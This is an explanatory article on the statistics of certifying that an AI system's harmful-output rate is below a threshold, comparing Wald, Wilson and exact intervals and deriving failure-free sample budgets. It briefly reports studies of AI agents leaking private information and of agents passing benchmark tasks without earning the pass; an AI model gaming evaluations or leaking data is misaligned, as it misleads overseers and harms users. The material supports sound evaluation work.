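# Wilson score intervals and sample budgets for certifying that an AI system's harmful-output rate is below a threshold

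## What does it mean to certify that a harmful-output rate is below a threshold?

The harmful-output rate of an AI system is the probability that one of its outputs is harmful. To certify that this rate is below a threshold, testers run the system many times, label each output harmful or harmless, and use the number of harmful outputs to calculate how high the true rate could plausibly be. The system passes if this upper bound is below the threshold.

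Even a low harmful-output rate matters when a system answers many queries. If a system answers a million queries a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, it produces one harmful output a day on average (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*).

A run is one output sampled from the system or, if the system is an agent that acts over many steps, one complete episode. The judge is the person, trained classifier or other language model that labels the runs. A failure is a run that the judge labels harmful. The number of runs is n, the number of failures is k, the true harmful-output rate is p and the threshold is θ (theta).

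### Why the same prompt gives different outputs

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that generates them. The model takes the text so far and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and feeds the longer text back in. The loop stops at an end-of-text token or a length limit.

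The probability of a complete answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and a harmful answer can be possible yet very unlikely. An unusual token early on can greatly change the rest of the answer, since every later probability depends on it. In one experiment, Nazeri and colleagues found an obscure token, "IAA", that the model rarely produced but that led to harmful answers once it appeared. Evaluators can't find p by listing every answer, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10^640 possible sequences of 128 tokens, so they estimate it from a sample.

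Temperature is a setting, T, that controls how adventurous the draw is. The model first computes a raw score z for each token, and the software divides the scores by T before turning them into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, one that opens a refusal and one that opens a harmful answer, and the refusal token scores 4 points higher. At temperature T = 1, the harmful token has a probability of 1.8%. At T = 0.5 it has 0.03%, and at T = 2 it has 12%. At T = 0, the software always takes the top-scoring token, a method called greedy decoding.

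Greedy decoding can give different answers to the same prompt, even though it should be deterministic. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four fairly small open models on 876 harmful prompts at four temperatures, with five random seeds (numbers that initialize the sampling) at each. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 7B gave identical text across all five seeds for only 17.6% of the prompts, probably because of rounding differences in GPU arithmetic. Higher temperatures made the safety decisions less stable. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of prompts whose label changed between seeds rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1.0.

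A higher temperature doesn't necessarily mean a higher p. Larsen found the lowest rate of compliance with harmful requests at temperature 1.0, perhaps because some of the output was too incoherent to help anyone. It is safest to assume that temperature changes p in a direction nobody knows in advance.

### What the rate depends on

People speak of a model's harm rate as though it were a fact about the model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, objects that the number also depends on how testers elicit and score the outputs, and that it can change while the model stays exactly as it was. For certification, p depends on five things:

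- the model version
- the distribution of prompts
- the sampling setting, such as the temperature
- the judge
- the surrounding system, meaning the standing instructions, filters, tools and memory around the model

The prompt distribution is the easiest of these to overlook. Suppose a chat system produces harmful output on 0.1% of ordinary requests and 5% of requests for something dangerous. If one request in ten is dangerous, then p = 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%. If one in a hundred is, then p = 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 5% ≈ 0.15%. The same model is therefore above a 0.5% threshold in the first case and below it in the second.

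A deployer who wants to pass has a reason to declare a mix of contexts that is less likely to elicit harmful outputs. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) therefore ties a certified claim to a frozen configuration (model version, prompts, tools, memory and resource limits) and a stated mix of contexts. No number of runs can show whether that mix resembles real use.

The sampling temperature and the surrounding system also affect p. With one prompt and one model, Nazeri and colleagues saw no harmful samples at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1.0. Anthropic ran many of the cyber evaluations in its system card for Claude Opus 5 with the production safeguards switched off, to find out what the model could do. It then tested the safeguarded system separately against an automated attacker and reported a very low attack success rate. Although both sets of results concern the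 same model, a certificate could not use one in place of the other.

### Runs, prompts and campaigns

Even with all five ingredients settled, published "failure rates" may measure different things. Suppose testers send each of ten prompts ten times. Nine prompts never produce a harmful output, and the tenth produces five. The failure rate is 5% if it means the share of outputs that are harmful, but 10% if it means the share of prompts that produce at least one harmful output.

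| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs per run | 5 of 100 runs | 5% |
| Prompts with at least one harmful run | 1 of 10 prompts | 10% |
| Attack campaigns that succeed | depends on what the attacker does | anywhere from 10% to 99.9% below |

The harmful-output rate p is the quantity in the top row. The share of prompts with at least one harmful run differs from p because it tends to grow with the number of runs per prompt, even when the system stays the same. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful queries to Llama-3.1-8B. With a single greedy answer to each, 1.6% of the queries produced a harmful output. With 10,000 samples per query at temperature 1.0, 74.0% produced at least one. The second result is alarming if the concern is a persistent user, but it does not mean that anywhere near 74% of the answers were harmful.

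A campaign is an attack made up of one or more attempts, and it succeeds if any attempt does. In the ten-prompt example, suppose the bad prompt's true failure probability is 50% and the others' is zero. An attacker who picks a prompt at random and sends it ten times succeeds in about 10% of campaigns. An attacker who sends each prompt once succeeds in 50%, and one who already knows the bad prompt and sends it ten times succeeds in 99.9%. Even if each independent attempt has only a 1% chance of success, 400 attempts give a 98% chance of at least one success.

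In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) call the choice among such counts the aggregation step and treat it as part of what an attack success rate means. Kaur warns that if an expert sends a hundred probes, adapting each to the previous answer, they make up one trial of the campaign, and setting n to 100 inflates the evidence.

Kaur illustrates the confusion with Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported a response more harmful than a fixed refusal for 4 of 328 prompts. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card did not give the number of harmful responses. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, there were between 4 and 20, so between 0.24% and 1.2% of the sampled responses were harmful. A claim about deployment has to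 be based on the share of harmful responses, because users receive responses, but readers cannot calculate that share from the card.

### The binomial model

To get from a count of failures to a statement about p, testers need a model of how the count arises. The usual one is the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of exactly k failures in n runs:

P(k failures) = C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k)

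Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n runs fail. For a system with a failure rate of p = 1%, the formula gives a 37% chance of no failures in 100 runs, a 37% chance of exactly one, and a 26% chance of two or more.

The formula rests on four assumptions.

Testers fix the number of trials, n, before they look at any results. If they instead stop when the results look good, the formula no longer applies, because it assumes a fixed n.

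Certification counts each run as either a failure or not, so someone has to decide how to count partial answers, and should do so before the test. Larsen's judge used three labels (refuse, partial and comply), and 24.9% of prompts changed label across temperatures and seeds. That figure fell to 17.8% when partial answers were counted as compliance and to 11.4% when they were counted as refusals.

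The constant-probability assumption is that every run has the same chance p of failing. Some prompts can be far riskier than others. If testers draw a fresh prompt at random from the declared distribution for each run, every run still has the same chance of failing before its prompt is drawn. The assumption breaks if somebody changes the model or its filters partway through testing.

**Independence** means that, given p, the result of one run carries no information about the result of another. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, adopts this as a practical approximation and warns that correlated outputs would make the uncertainty estimates too optimistic. Repeated runs of one risky prompt are an obvious possible source of such correlation.

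### What 95% confidence promises

An upper confidence bound is a number U that testers compute from k and n by a rule they chose beforehand, such as Wilson's interval or the Clopper-Pearson ("exact") method. The true rate p is fixed, but U varies because another test of the same system could give a different count. A 95% rule is meant to give a U at or above p in at least 95% of repeated tests, whatever the value of p. The method's coverage is the share of tests in which U is actually at or above p. For an approximate method, coverage may fall below 95%.

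A system passes if U is below θ. If its true rate is at or above θ, it passes only when U falls below the true rate, which happens in at most 5% of tests if the method meets its stated guarantee. That 5% is the error level, α. deVadoss bases certification on this guarantee, using the exact bound.

The chance that a system that passes is safe depends on how many of the tested systems are unsafe, so 95% confidence in the test does not mean a 95% chance that the system is safe. Suppose the threshold is 1% and a system passes only if 300 runs show no failure. A system with p = 1% passes 4.9% of the time, and one with p = 0.1% passes 74% of the time. If 1,000 systems take the test, 900 with the unsafe rate and 100 with the safe one, about 44 unsafe systems and 74 safe ones pass, so 37% of the certificates are wrong. With the same test but 900 safe systems and 100 unsafe ones, fewer than 1% are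 wrong.

*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) likewise notes that its bound for audits with no errors has coverage over repeated audits of a fixed size, but doesn't give a probability for the rate itself. Calculating such a probability requires a prior probability that the system is unsafe. Kaur's analysis includes this explicitly, multiplying the prior odds by the strength of the test evidence.

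### Two ways to be wrong

A certification test can pass an unsafe system, which is false certification, or fail a safe one. The error level limits only false certification. For the 300-run test above, the chance of passing looks like this:

| True rate p | Is p below the 1% threshold? | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | yes | 97% |
| 0.1% | yes | 74% |
| 0.5% | yes | 22% |
| 1% | no | 4.9% |
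| 2% | no | 0.2% |

The system in the 0.5% row fails half as often as the threshold allows, yet it is denied certification more than three times in four. Using more runs and allowing a few failures would improve its chance of passing, but lowering the error level without adding runs would reduce it.

Failing the test is therefore weak evidence of danger. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on agents that act in sequences of steps, builds this asymmetry into its definition of a valid evaluator. The evaluator must have at most an α chance of ever certifying a system whose risk is above the limit, and it must eventually certify a system that never fails. It may return "unresolved" for every other safe system. "Unresolved" seems a better word than "failed" for a system with one failure in 300 runs.

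The right balance between the two errors depends on how bad each one is. Kaur gives the example of a regulator who thinks deploying an unsafe model is a hundred times worse than an unnecessary delay, and who initially considers harmful-output rates of 1% and 0.5% equally likely. That regulator should require 915 prompts without a failure before approving the model.

### Certifying one system and comparing two

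A new model can be safer than the last one, as safety reports often say, without having a harmful-output rate below a given threshold. If the old model fails in 4% of runs and the new one in 2%, a large enough test will show a real improvement, but neither model meets a 1% threshold. A system can also be certified as below the threshold and still be worse than a competitor.

Comparing two models also takes more prompts than certifying one. Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,679 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting that one model fails half as often as another, at 0.5% against 1%. Certifying that a single model's rate is below 1%, while keeping the chance of false certification below 5%, takes 299 prompts. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts, is large enough for that certification, but testers using it would detect the difference between the two models only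 22.6% of the time.

A larger sample does not make it valid to compare two different quantities. Chouldechova and colleagues give the medical analogy that nobody would accept a new treatment as better because its two-year survival rate is higher than the old treatment's three-year survival rate. Comparing one model's share of harmful runs with another's share of prompts that produced at least one harmful run is the same mistake.

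## How does the Wilson interval work?

A test produces an observed failure rate, p̂ = k/n (read "p-hat"), and an interval method turns it into a range of plausible values for the true rate p. Wilson's method corrects a flaw in the older, simpler Wald interval, which shrinks to the single point 0 when a test finds no failures.

### The Wald interval and its failure at zero

If testers repeated the same test many times, p̂ would scatter around p. The standard error, which is the standard deviation of that scatter, equals √(p(1 − p)/n). When the scatter roughly follows the bell-shaped normal curve, p̂ lands within 1.96 standard errors of p in 95% of tests. Testers don't know p, so the textbook method puts p̂ in its place:

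p̂ ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The multiplier z is 1.96 for a 95% Wald interval. Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, trace the Wald interval back to Laplace in 1812. For five failures in 100 runs, the 95% interval is 5% ± 4.3%, or 0.7% to 9.3%, which looks sensible.

If no run fails, p̂ and the term under the square root are both 0, so the Wald interval is [0, 0], whether there were ten runs or ten million. A system that fails in 10% of its runs has a 35% chance of completing ten runs without a failure, and the Wald interval would then put its failure rate at exactly zero, below any positive threshold.

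With one failure in 300 runs, the 95% normal-approximation (Wald) interval runs from −0.32% to 0.99%, which includes negative rates that are impossible.

The Wald interval uses p̂ both as its center and to calculate its standard error. If a test happens to produce fewer harmful outputs than expected from the true rate, p̂ is too low and the standard error is too small, so the interval may be too narrow to include the true rate.

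### Deriving Wilson's interval

Edwin B. Wilson avoided the substitution in a 1927 paper. His method checks, for each candidate rate p, whether the observed p̂ would be surprising if p were the true rate. The interval consists of every p for which p̂ would not be surprising.

A candidate passes if p̂ lies within z standard errors of it, using the standard error that the candidate itself implies:

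|p̂ − p| ≤ z · √(p(1 − p)/n)

Statisticians call this check the score test, and collecting the values that pass is "inverting" the test. To find those values without trying them one by one, square both sides:

(p̂ − p)² ≤ z² · p(1 − p)/n

Multiply out and move everything to the left:

(1 + z²/n) · p² − (2p̂ + z²/n) · p + p̂² ≤ 0

The left-hand side is a quadratic in p whose graph opens upwards, so it is zero or negative only between its two roots. The quadratic formula gives those roots, which are the two ends of Wilson's interval:

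[ p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z · √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

As n grows, the terms containing z²/n and z²/n² shrink toward zero, and the Wilson formula approaches the Wald formula. These terms matter most when n is small or p̂ is close to 0 or 1.

### Why it works when nothing fails

If 300 runs produce no failures, the Wilson interval includes a candidate rate of 1%. A system with that rate has a standard error of 0.57%, so its margin is 1.96 × 0.57% = 1.13%, and the observed rate of 0 is only 1 percentage point away. The interval excludes a candidate rate of 2%, because the margin at that rate is 1.58% and the observed rate is 2 percentage points away. The Wald interval uses only the standard error at p = 0, which is zero because a system with that rate never fails.

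With p̂ = 0 the whole formula simplifies. The lower limit is 0 and the upper limit is

z²/(n + z²)

which is always above zero and falls as testers add runs.

Wilson's interval is not centred on p̂. Agresti and Coull write its midpoint as a weighted average of p̂ and one half:

midpoint = p̂ · n/(n + z²) + ½ · z²/(n + z²)

For 95% confidence, z² is about 4, so the midpoint is close to (k + 2)/(n + 4), the failure rate after adding two imaginary failures and two imaginary harmless runs. With no failures, the midpoint is 14% after ten runs and 0.63% after 300, because the weight on one half falls to 1.3%. The interval's width depends on a similar weighted average of the variance at p̂ and the variance at one half. When p̂ = 0, the variance at p̂ is zero, so all of the width comes from the variance at one half.

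The midpoint of the Wilson interval is usually a poor estimate of a harmful-output rate. Agresti and Coull calculated that (k + 2)/(n + 4) has a smaller mean squared error than k/n only when p is between about 11% and 89% for the smallest samples, and between about 21% and 79% for large ones. A serious candidate for certification at 1% has a rate far below both ranges, so its test report should give k/n as the estimate and use Wilson's formula only for the limits.

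### Two worked examples

**No failures in 300 runs.** With z = 1.96, z² is 3.8416.

- z²/n = 3.8416/300 = 0.012805, and z²/(2n) = 0.006403.
- The term after the ± sign is 1.96 × √(0 + 3.8416/360,000) = 0.006403.
- The lower limit is (0.006403 − 0.006403)/1.012805 = 0.
- The upper limit is (0.006403 + 0.006403)/1.012805 = 0.01264, or 1.26%.

The shortcut also gives 3.8416/303.8416 = 1.26%. This is above 1%, although 300 clean runs were enough to pass the 1% test in the previous section, because that test used a one-sided bound. A one-sided bound puts the whole 5% error allowance on the upper end instead of splitting it between the two ends.

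**Three failures in 1,000 runs.** The observed rate is 0.003.

- z²/n = 0.003842, and z²/(2n) = 0.001921.
- p̂(1 − p̂)/n = 0.003 × 0.997/1,000 = 0.000002991.
- z²/(4n²) = 3.8416/4,000,000 = 0.000000960.
- The term after the ± sign is 1.96 × √0.000003951 = 0.003896.
- The lower limit is (0.003 + 0.001921 − 0.003896)/1.003842 = 0.00102, or 0.10%.
- The upper limit is (0.003 + 0.001921 + 0.003896)/1.003842 = 0.00878, or 0.88%.

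The Wald interval for the same data runs from −0.04% to 0.64%. Even with 1,000 runs, the choice of formula can determine whether the system passes. If the threshold were 0.7%, the system would pass using Wald's upper limit but not using Wilson's.

### How often the intervals contain the true rate

Both intervals rely on a normal approximation, but statisticians can calculate their actual coverage exactly. For a given n and p, they calculate the interval for every possible k, then add up the binomial probabilities of the k values whose intervals contain p.

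Agresti and Coull did this for nominal 95% intervals and averaged the results over all values of p from 0 to 1:

| Runs | Wald | Wilson | Exact (Clopper-Pearson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64.1% | 95.5% | 99.0% |
| 15 | 81.9% | 95.3% | 98.0% |
| 30 | 87.5% | 95.2% | 97.3% |
| 50 | 90.1% | 95.2% | 96.9% |
| 100 | 92.2% | 95.1% | 96.5% |

The Wilson interval's average coverage is impressive even with five runs. But that average weights all values of p equally, so systems that fail half the time count as much as the low-rate systems people want to certify. Agresti and Coull got similar results when they gave lower rates more weight, but the mean rate was still 10%.

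In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) found that the Wald interval's coverage jumps up and down as n or p changes, and that more data can make it worse. With p = 0.5, coverage is 95.1% at 17 runs but 91.9% at 40. With 100 runs, it is 95.2% if p is 10.6% and 91.1% if p is 10.7%. They list Newcombe (1998) among several earlier studies that had found erratically poor coverage even when p was not close to 0 or 1.

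The jumps are largest for rare events. Brown and colleagues had industrial defects in mind when they chose p = 0.5%, but it is also a plausible harmful-output rate:

| Runs | Wald coverage at p = 0.5% |
|---|---|
| 591 | 94.5% |
| 592 | 79.2% |
| 953 | 94.8% |
| 954 | 85.2% |
| 1,279 | 87.5% |
| 1,876 | 89.8% |

One extra run can do this because k has to be a whole number. With one failure, Wald's upper limit is 0.5006% at 591 runs and 0.4997% at 592, which is just below the true rate of 0.5%. At 592 runs, 15% of tests have exactly one failure. Another 5% have none, and their upper limits were already too low at 591 runs. If the threshold were 0.5%, a tester relying on Wald's upper limit would falsely certify this system about 20% of the time, rather than the 2.5% intended for the upper end of a 95% interval.

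Textbooks often recommend the Wald interval only when the expected number of failures, np, is at least 5. Brown and colleagues showed that even with this restriction, its worst coverage in large samples is 87.0%, compared with 93.6% for the Wilson interval. A tester also can't check the condition without knowing p, and the hoped-for result of zero failures is likely only when np is well below 5.

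The Wilson interval's coverage drops when the true rate is close to zero. At 100 runs, Agresti and Coull found a minimum coverage of 83.8%, at a true rate of about 0.2%. As the number of runs n grows, the dip moves closer to zero, to a true rate of p ≈ 0.1765/n, but coverage there still falls to about 83.8%.

The dip occurs because a single failure can put the whole interval above the true rate. In the 300-run test, Wilson's lower limit with one failure is 0.0589%. If the true rate is slightly lower, at 0.058%, about 84% of tests produce no failures, and their intervals contain the true rate. The other 16% produce at least one failure, and their intervals lie entirely above it.

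The dip does not lead to false certification, which requires the upper limit to be too low. The interval misses because its lower limit is too high, which makes the system look more dangerous than it is. The repairs that the two papers propose for tests with very few failures reduce the lower limit and leave the upper one unchanged. Agresti and Coull play down the dip for a different reason, that it affects so few values of p: at 100 runs, coverage is below 90% for only 0.2% of the range from 0 to 1. This is less reassuring in safety testing, because good systems have rates in that small part of the range.

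Studies of two-sided intervals add misses at both ends together, so they can't settle whether Wilson's upper limit is good enough for a certificate. The one-sided Wilson bound needs its own check. Brown and colleagues warn that one-sided intervals behave differently, because the skew of the binomial distribution can cause larger errors in them.

Statisticians disagree about what "95%" should mean. Agresti and Coull think most practitioners read it as average performance, and they prefer coverage that is usually near 95% to a guarantee that makes the intervals wider. Brown and colleagues call the exact interval "wastefully conservative", and for 40 or fewer trials they recommend Wilson's interval or a similar Bayesian one. They make an exception for users who insist on at least 95% coverage at every p. Someone who signs a safety certificate arguably belongs in that exception, because the certificate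 concerns one system with one unknown rate, and average coverage over other possible rates doesn't protect that system's users.

### Small language-model evaluations

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found that researchers who reported error bars for language models still mostly used the normal approximation, decades after these results. The central limit theorem (CLT) implies that the average of many independent results is approximately normal, but specialised evaluations often have too few results for this to hold. Expert-written questions are expensive, and researchers often split large benchmarks into small sub-tasks that need separate error bars. On a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions, Bowyer and colleagues found some Wald intervals with zero width and others that extended outside the range from 0 to 1.

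They then simulated evaluations with known success rates. They drew 100 rates at random between 0 and 1, and for each rate generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). At 100 questions, the nominal 95% Wald interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed data, also fell short of 95%. Wilson's interval performed well, as did a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every rate as equally likely. For 0 failures in 300 runs, that Bayesian interval has an upper limit of 1.22%, close to Wilson's 1.26%.

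The paper's full title warns against using the CLT with "fewer than a few hundred datapoints", which a safety tester could take to mean that 600 runs are enough. Bowyer and colleagues say they chose vague wording to avoid implying a fixed cut-off. Their simulation also spread the true rates evenly between 0 and 1, so very few were below 1%. The 592-run example, in which the Wald interval fails badly, is the better guide for rates that low. The Wilson interval also had the wrong coverage when questions came in related groups, and the same problem arises when testers run the same prompt repeatedly.

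### Wilson intervals in recent safety papers

Several safety papers from 2026 report Wilson intervals, often because the researchers expected rates near 0 or 1. The formula can be applied to any count of yes-or-no trials, so the meaning of the interval depends on what the researchers counted.

*Not the Same Protector* (2026) compares how language models intervene to protect users across different interfaces. It has 30 trials for each combination of model and condition, all based on one scenario. Where a behaviour never appeared, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 11.4%. According to the paper, its intervals describe sampling variation within each combination and don't support conclusions about other scenarios. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of advice that loses sight of the user's goal, gives an upper limit of 5.6% for 0 cases in 65. A Wald interval would run from 0 to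 0 for both results, but their Wilson upper limits are far too high to support a 1% threshold.

*SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), which tests models that control robots, treats each complete episode as one trial. It covers 22,500 episodes in 81 groups, or about 278 per group, and reports how often the robot violated each safety specification. The paper justifies using Wilson's interval instead of the exact one on the grounds that Wilson's is tighter and stays stable near 0 and 1. That is a good reason when describing a benchmark result, but it is less persuasive for certification, because the exact interval is wider in order to guarantee coverage.

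Other researchers use the number of tasks as n. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) does this when looking for agents that pass benchmark tasks without earning the pass. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) do the same in AgentCIScope, a benchmark of 936 office-style tasks in which an agent might send private information to the wrong person. They ran every task five times with each agent and calculated two leakage rates. Claude Opus 5, running in Anthropic's Claude Code software, leaked something on the first run of 32.5% of tasks (Wilson interval 29.6% to 35.5%) and in at least one of the five runs on 46.0% of tasks (42.9% to 49.2%).

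Both intervals use n = 936, although the 46.0% comes from 4,680 runs. Only the first-run figure estimates a harmful-output rate per run, and it applies to a deliberately difficult set of tasks, because Guo and colleagues kept only those on which another agent had already leaked information.

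## How many failure-free runs does a threshold require?

Suppose testers want to certify that a system's harmful-output rate is below 1%, at an error level of 5%, and every run is harmless. They need 268 runs with the one-sided Wilson bound and 299 with the exact bound, but only the 299-run test keeps the chance of false certification at or below 5%.

The zero-failure budget is the smallest number of runs that can certify a threshold if none fails. Under a given method, certification always takes at least this many runs, because any failure raises the upper bound on the harmful-output rate and testers then need more runs to bring it below the threshold.

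### Two formulas for the budget

With no failures, Wilson's upper bound is z²/(n + z²). The system passes if this is below θ, and rearranging gives the budget:

n > z²(1 − θ)/θ

For 95% one-sided confidence, z is 1.645 and z² is 2.706. At a threshold of 1%, the formula gives 2.706 × 99 = 267.9, so testers need 268 runs.

Clopper and Pearson published the exact bound in 1934. Like Wilson, they inverted a test, but they used binomial probabilities where Wilson used the normal curve. Their upper bound U is the rate at which a system would produce k or fewer failures with probability exactly α:

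Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) · U^i · (1 − U)^(n − i) = α

Software usually has to solve this numerically. With no failures only one term remains, (1 − U)^n = α, so U = 1 − α^(1/n). *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the same limit for small clinical trials in which no patient has the adverse event. Setting U below θ gives

n > ln α / ln(1 − θ)

At 1% and α = 0.05, this is −2.996/−0.01005 = 298.1, or 299 runs.

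When θ is small, ln(1 − θ) is very close to −θ, and −ln 0.05 is very close to 3. The exact budget is therefore about 3/θ, and the bound after n clean runs is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularized in a 1983 medical paper. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* later explained it to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or no complications.

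| Threshold | Wilson budget | Exact budget | Rule of three | Chance that a system exactly at the threshold passes with Wilson's budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 268 | 299 | 300 | 6.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,703 | 2,995 | 3,000 | 6.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 27,053 | 29,956 | 30,000 | 6.7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 270,552 | 299,572 | 300,000 | 6.7% |

Kaur gives the same exact budgets and compares them with eight safety benchmarks of 250 to 2,100 prompts. Seven of the eight are large enough for the 1% threshold, and none is large enough for 0.1%. A system with a 0.1% failure rate has a 12% chance of completing 2,100 prompts without a failure, and a 59% chance of completing the 520 in AdvBench without one.

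The rule of three gives an upper bound, but people sometimes use it as an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, notes that regulatory guidance favours the rule for assigning frequencies to side effects that first appear after a drug is on the market, and that this can make a side effect absent from the trials look more common than it is.

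### Where the 31 runs go

A zero-failure test passes a system if none of its n runs fails. A system whose true failure rate is θ passes with probability (1 − θ)^n, whatever formula the tester used to choose n. At θ = 1%, this probability is 4.95% for 299 runs and 6.8% for 268 runs, the latter about a third more than the 5% the tester meant to allow.

Wilson's formula requires 31 fewer runs only because it allows a higher chance of false certification. A tester who accepts a 6.8% chance can also stop at 268 runs under the exact method, and should then report 93.2% confidence. The shorter test helps safe systems only slightly. A system with a true rate of 0.1% passes the 268-run test 76% of the time and the 299-run test 74% of the time.

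The shortfall comes from the normal approximation. A system that fails 1% of the time has an average of 2.68 failures in 268 runs, with a standard deviation of 1.63, so a count of zero is 1.645 standard deviations below the average. Under a normal curve, the probability of a result at or below that point is 5%. But the real distribution is skewed and can't go below zero, and the probability of zero failures is 6.8%.

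### Why the order reverses at z = 1.96

Most software reports two-sided 95% intervals, which use z = 1.96. The upper end of such an interval is a one-sided 97.5% bound. For a 1% threshold, Wilson's formula then requires 381 failure-free runs, while the exact formula with α = 0.025 requires 368. Wilson's budget is now 13 runs larger than necessary, so a system whose true harmful-output rate is exactly 1% passes 2.2% of the time instead of the permitted 2.5%.

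For small thresholds, Wilson's budget is about z²/θ and the exact budget is about −ln α/θ. Which is larger depends almost entirely on whether z² is larger than −ln α:

| Error level α | z² | −ln α | Wilson budget at 1% | Exact budget at 1% | False certification with Wilson's budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.64 | 2.30 | 163 | 230 | 19.4% |
| 5% | 2.71 | 3.00 | 268 | 299 | 6.8% |
| 2.5% | 3.84 | 3.69 | 381 | 368 | 2.2% |
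| 1% | 5.41 | 4.61 | 536 | 459 | 0.46% |
| 0.1% | 9.55 | 6.91 | 946 | 688 | 0.007% |

The two quantities are equal at α ≈ 0.031, or about 97% one-sided confidence. Wilson's budget is too small if α is above that and too large if it is below.

Wilson's budget misses the intended error level because the normal curve's tail area shrinks more slowly, as z grows, than the real chance of seeing no failures. With this budget, a system at the threshold has about z² expected failures, so its chance of having none is about e^(−z²), while the tail area shrinks only about as fast as e^(−z²/2). At strict error levels, the normal curve therefore greatly overstates the chance of seeing no failures, and Wilson's formula requires hundreds of unnecessary runs. At a 10% error level, the curve understates that chance by nearly half.

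If a safety report specifies only "a 95% Wilson bound", the required budget could be 268 runs if the bound is one-sided or 381 if it is two-sided. This choice affects the budget more than the choice between Wilson and exact bounds, so a certificate should state α and whether the bound is one-sided.

### What statisticians found about the one-sided Wilson bound

Thulin's *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) compared the exact one-sided bound with several approximate ones but left out Wilson's because of its "very poor performance". He relied on a 2005 paper by Tony Cai, which studied one-sided intervals and proposed a correction for the skew of the binomial distribution.

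Errors at the two ends of a two-sided interval can cancel out, so Liu and Kott, in *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion* (2009), calculated the one-sided coverage of ten methods for samples of 30. They found that Wilson's bounds are systematically biased.

When the true rate is low, however, Wilson's upper bound mostly errs on the side of caution. In *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, Garthwaite, Moustafa and Elfadaly also found that, with 20 trials and a nominal level of 97.5%, the bound's coverage is mostly above 97.5% when the true rate is small and mostly below it when the rate is large. This seems to contradict the 6.8% figure.

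This happens because coverage follows a saw-tooth pattern as the true rate changes. With 268 runs, the coverage of Wilson's one-sided 95% bound is 93.2% at a true rate of 1%. It climbs to 98.9% as the rate approaches 1.65%, then drops again. Average coverage over that stretch is 96.8%. But a tester who chooses the smallest passing n gets a zero-failure bound just below the threshold, which puts the threshold at the bottom of a tooth, so the average overstates the coverage there.

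Cai's correction makes this problem worse. It improves coverage over most of the range, and Liu and Kott rate it among the best methods overall, but they found that its coverage drops to 88% near the edge, just before the stretch where coverage becomes 100%. Cai's formula requires only 203 failure-free runs for a 1% threshold, and a system that fails exactly 1% of the time would pass that test 13% of the time.

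In *Some Properties of the Exact and Score Methods for Binomial Proportion*, Krishnamoorthy and Peng calculated how many trials the score test (the test behind Wilson's interval) and the exact test need for an 80% chance of detecting a given difference at α = 0.05. For one-sided tests, the score test had more power only when its actual error rate was above 5%. When they required that rate to stay within 5%, both tests needed the same number of trials in every case they tabulated. For example, either test needs 501 trials to show that a rate is below 30% when it is really 25%.

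Their cases involve much higher rates than a safety threshold, but the zero-failure test at α = 0.05 fits the pattern. Wilson's plan also needs 299 runs to keep false certification at or below 5%. The equivalence doesn't hold at every error level. At α = 0.025, 370 failure-free runs are enough to certify under the exact formula but not under Wilson's.

### Is the exact guarantee worth paying for?

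Many statisticians advise against exact intervals. Agresti and Coull prefer coverage that is usually near 95% to coverage that is guaranteed to be at least 95%. They found that with 100 trials, the coverage of Wilson's two-sided interval is closer to 95% than the exact interval's for 96% of the possible values of p.

Regulators differ on which interval to use. Thulin says some require exact intervals because their coverage can't fall below the stated level. When Krishnamoorthy and Peng wrote, Washington State's health department recommended the score interval, and draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration allowed either.

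Thulin quantified the disadvantage of exact intervals. A two-sided exact interval is longer than Wilson's by about 1/n on average, almost regardless of the true rate or the confidence level. A 95% interval 5 percentage points wide takes about 40 more observations with the exact method than with the Jeffreys method, a Bayesian alternative. If the true rate is 5%, that is about 40 out of 330. For one-sided exact bounds, the disadvantage is smallest when the true rate is one half and grows as the rate approaches 1 or 0, and safety testers work near 0.

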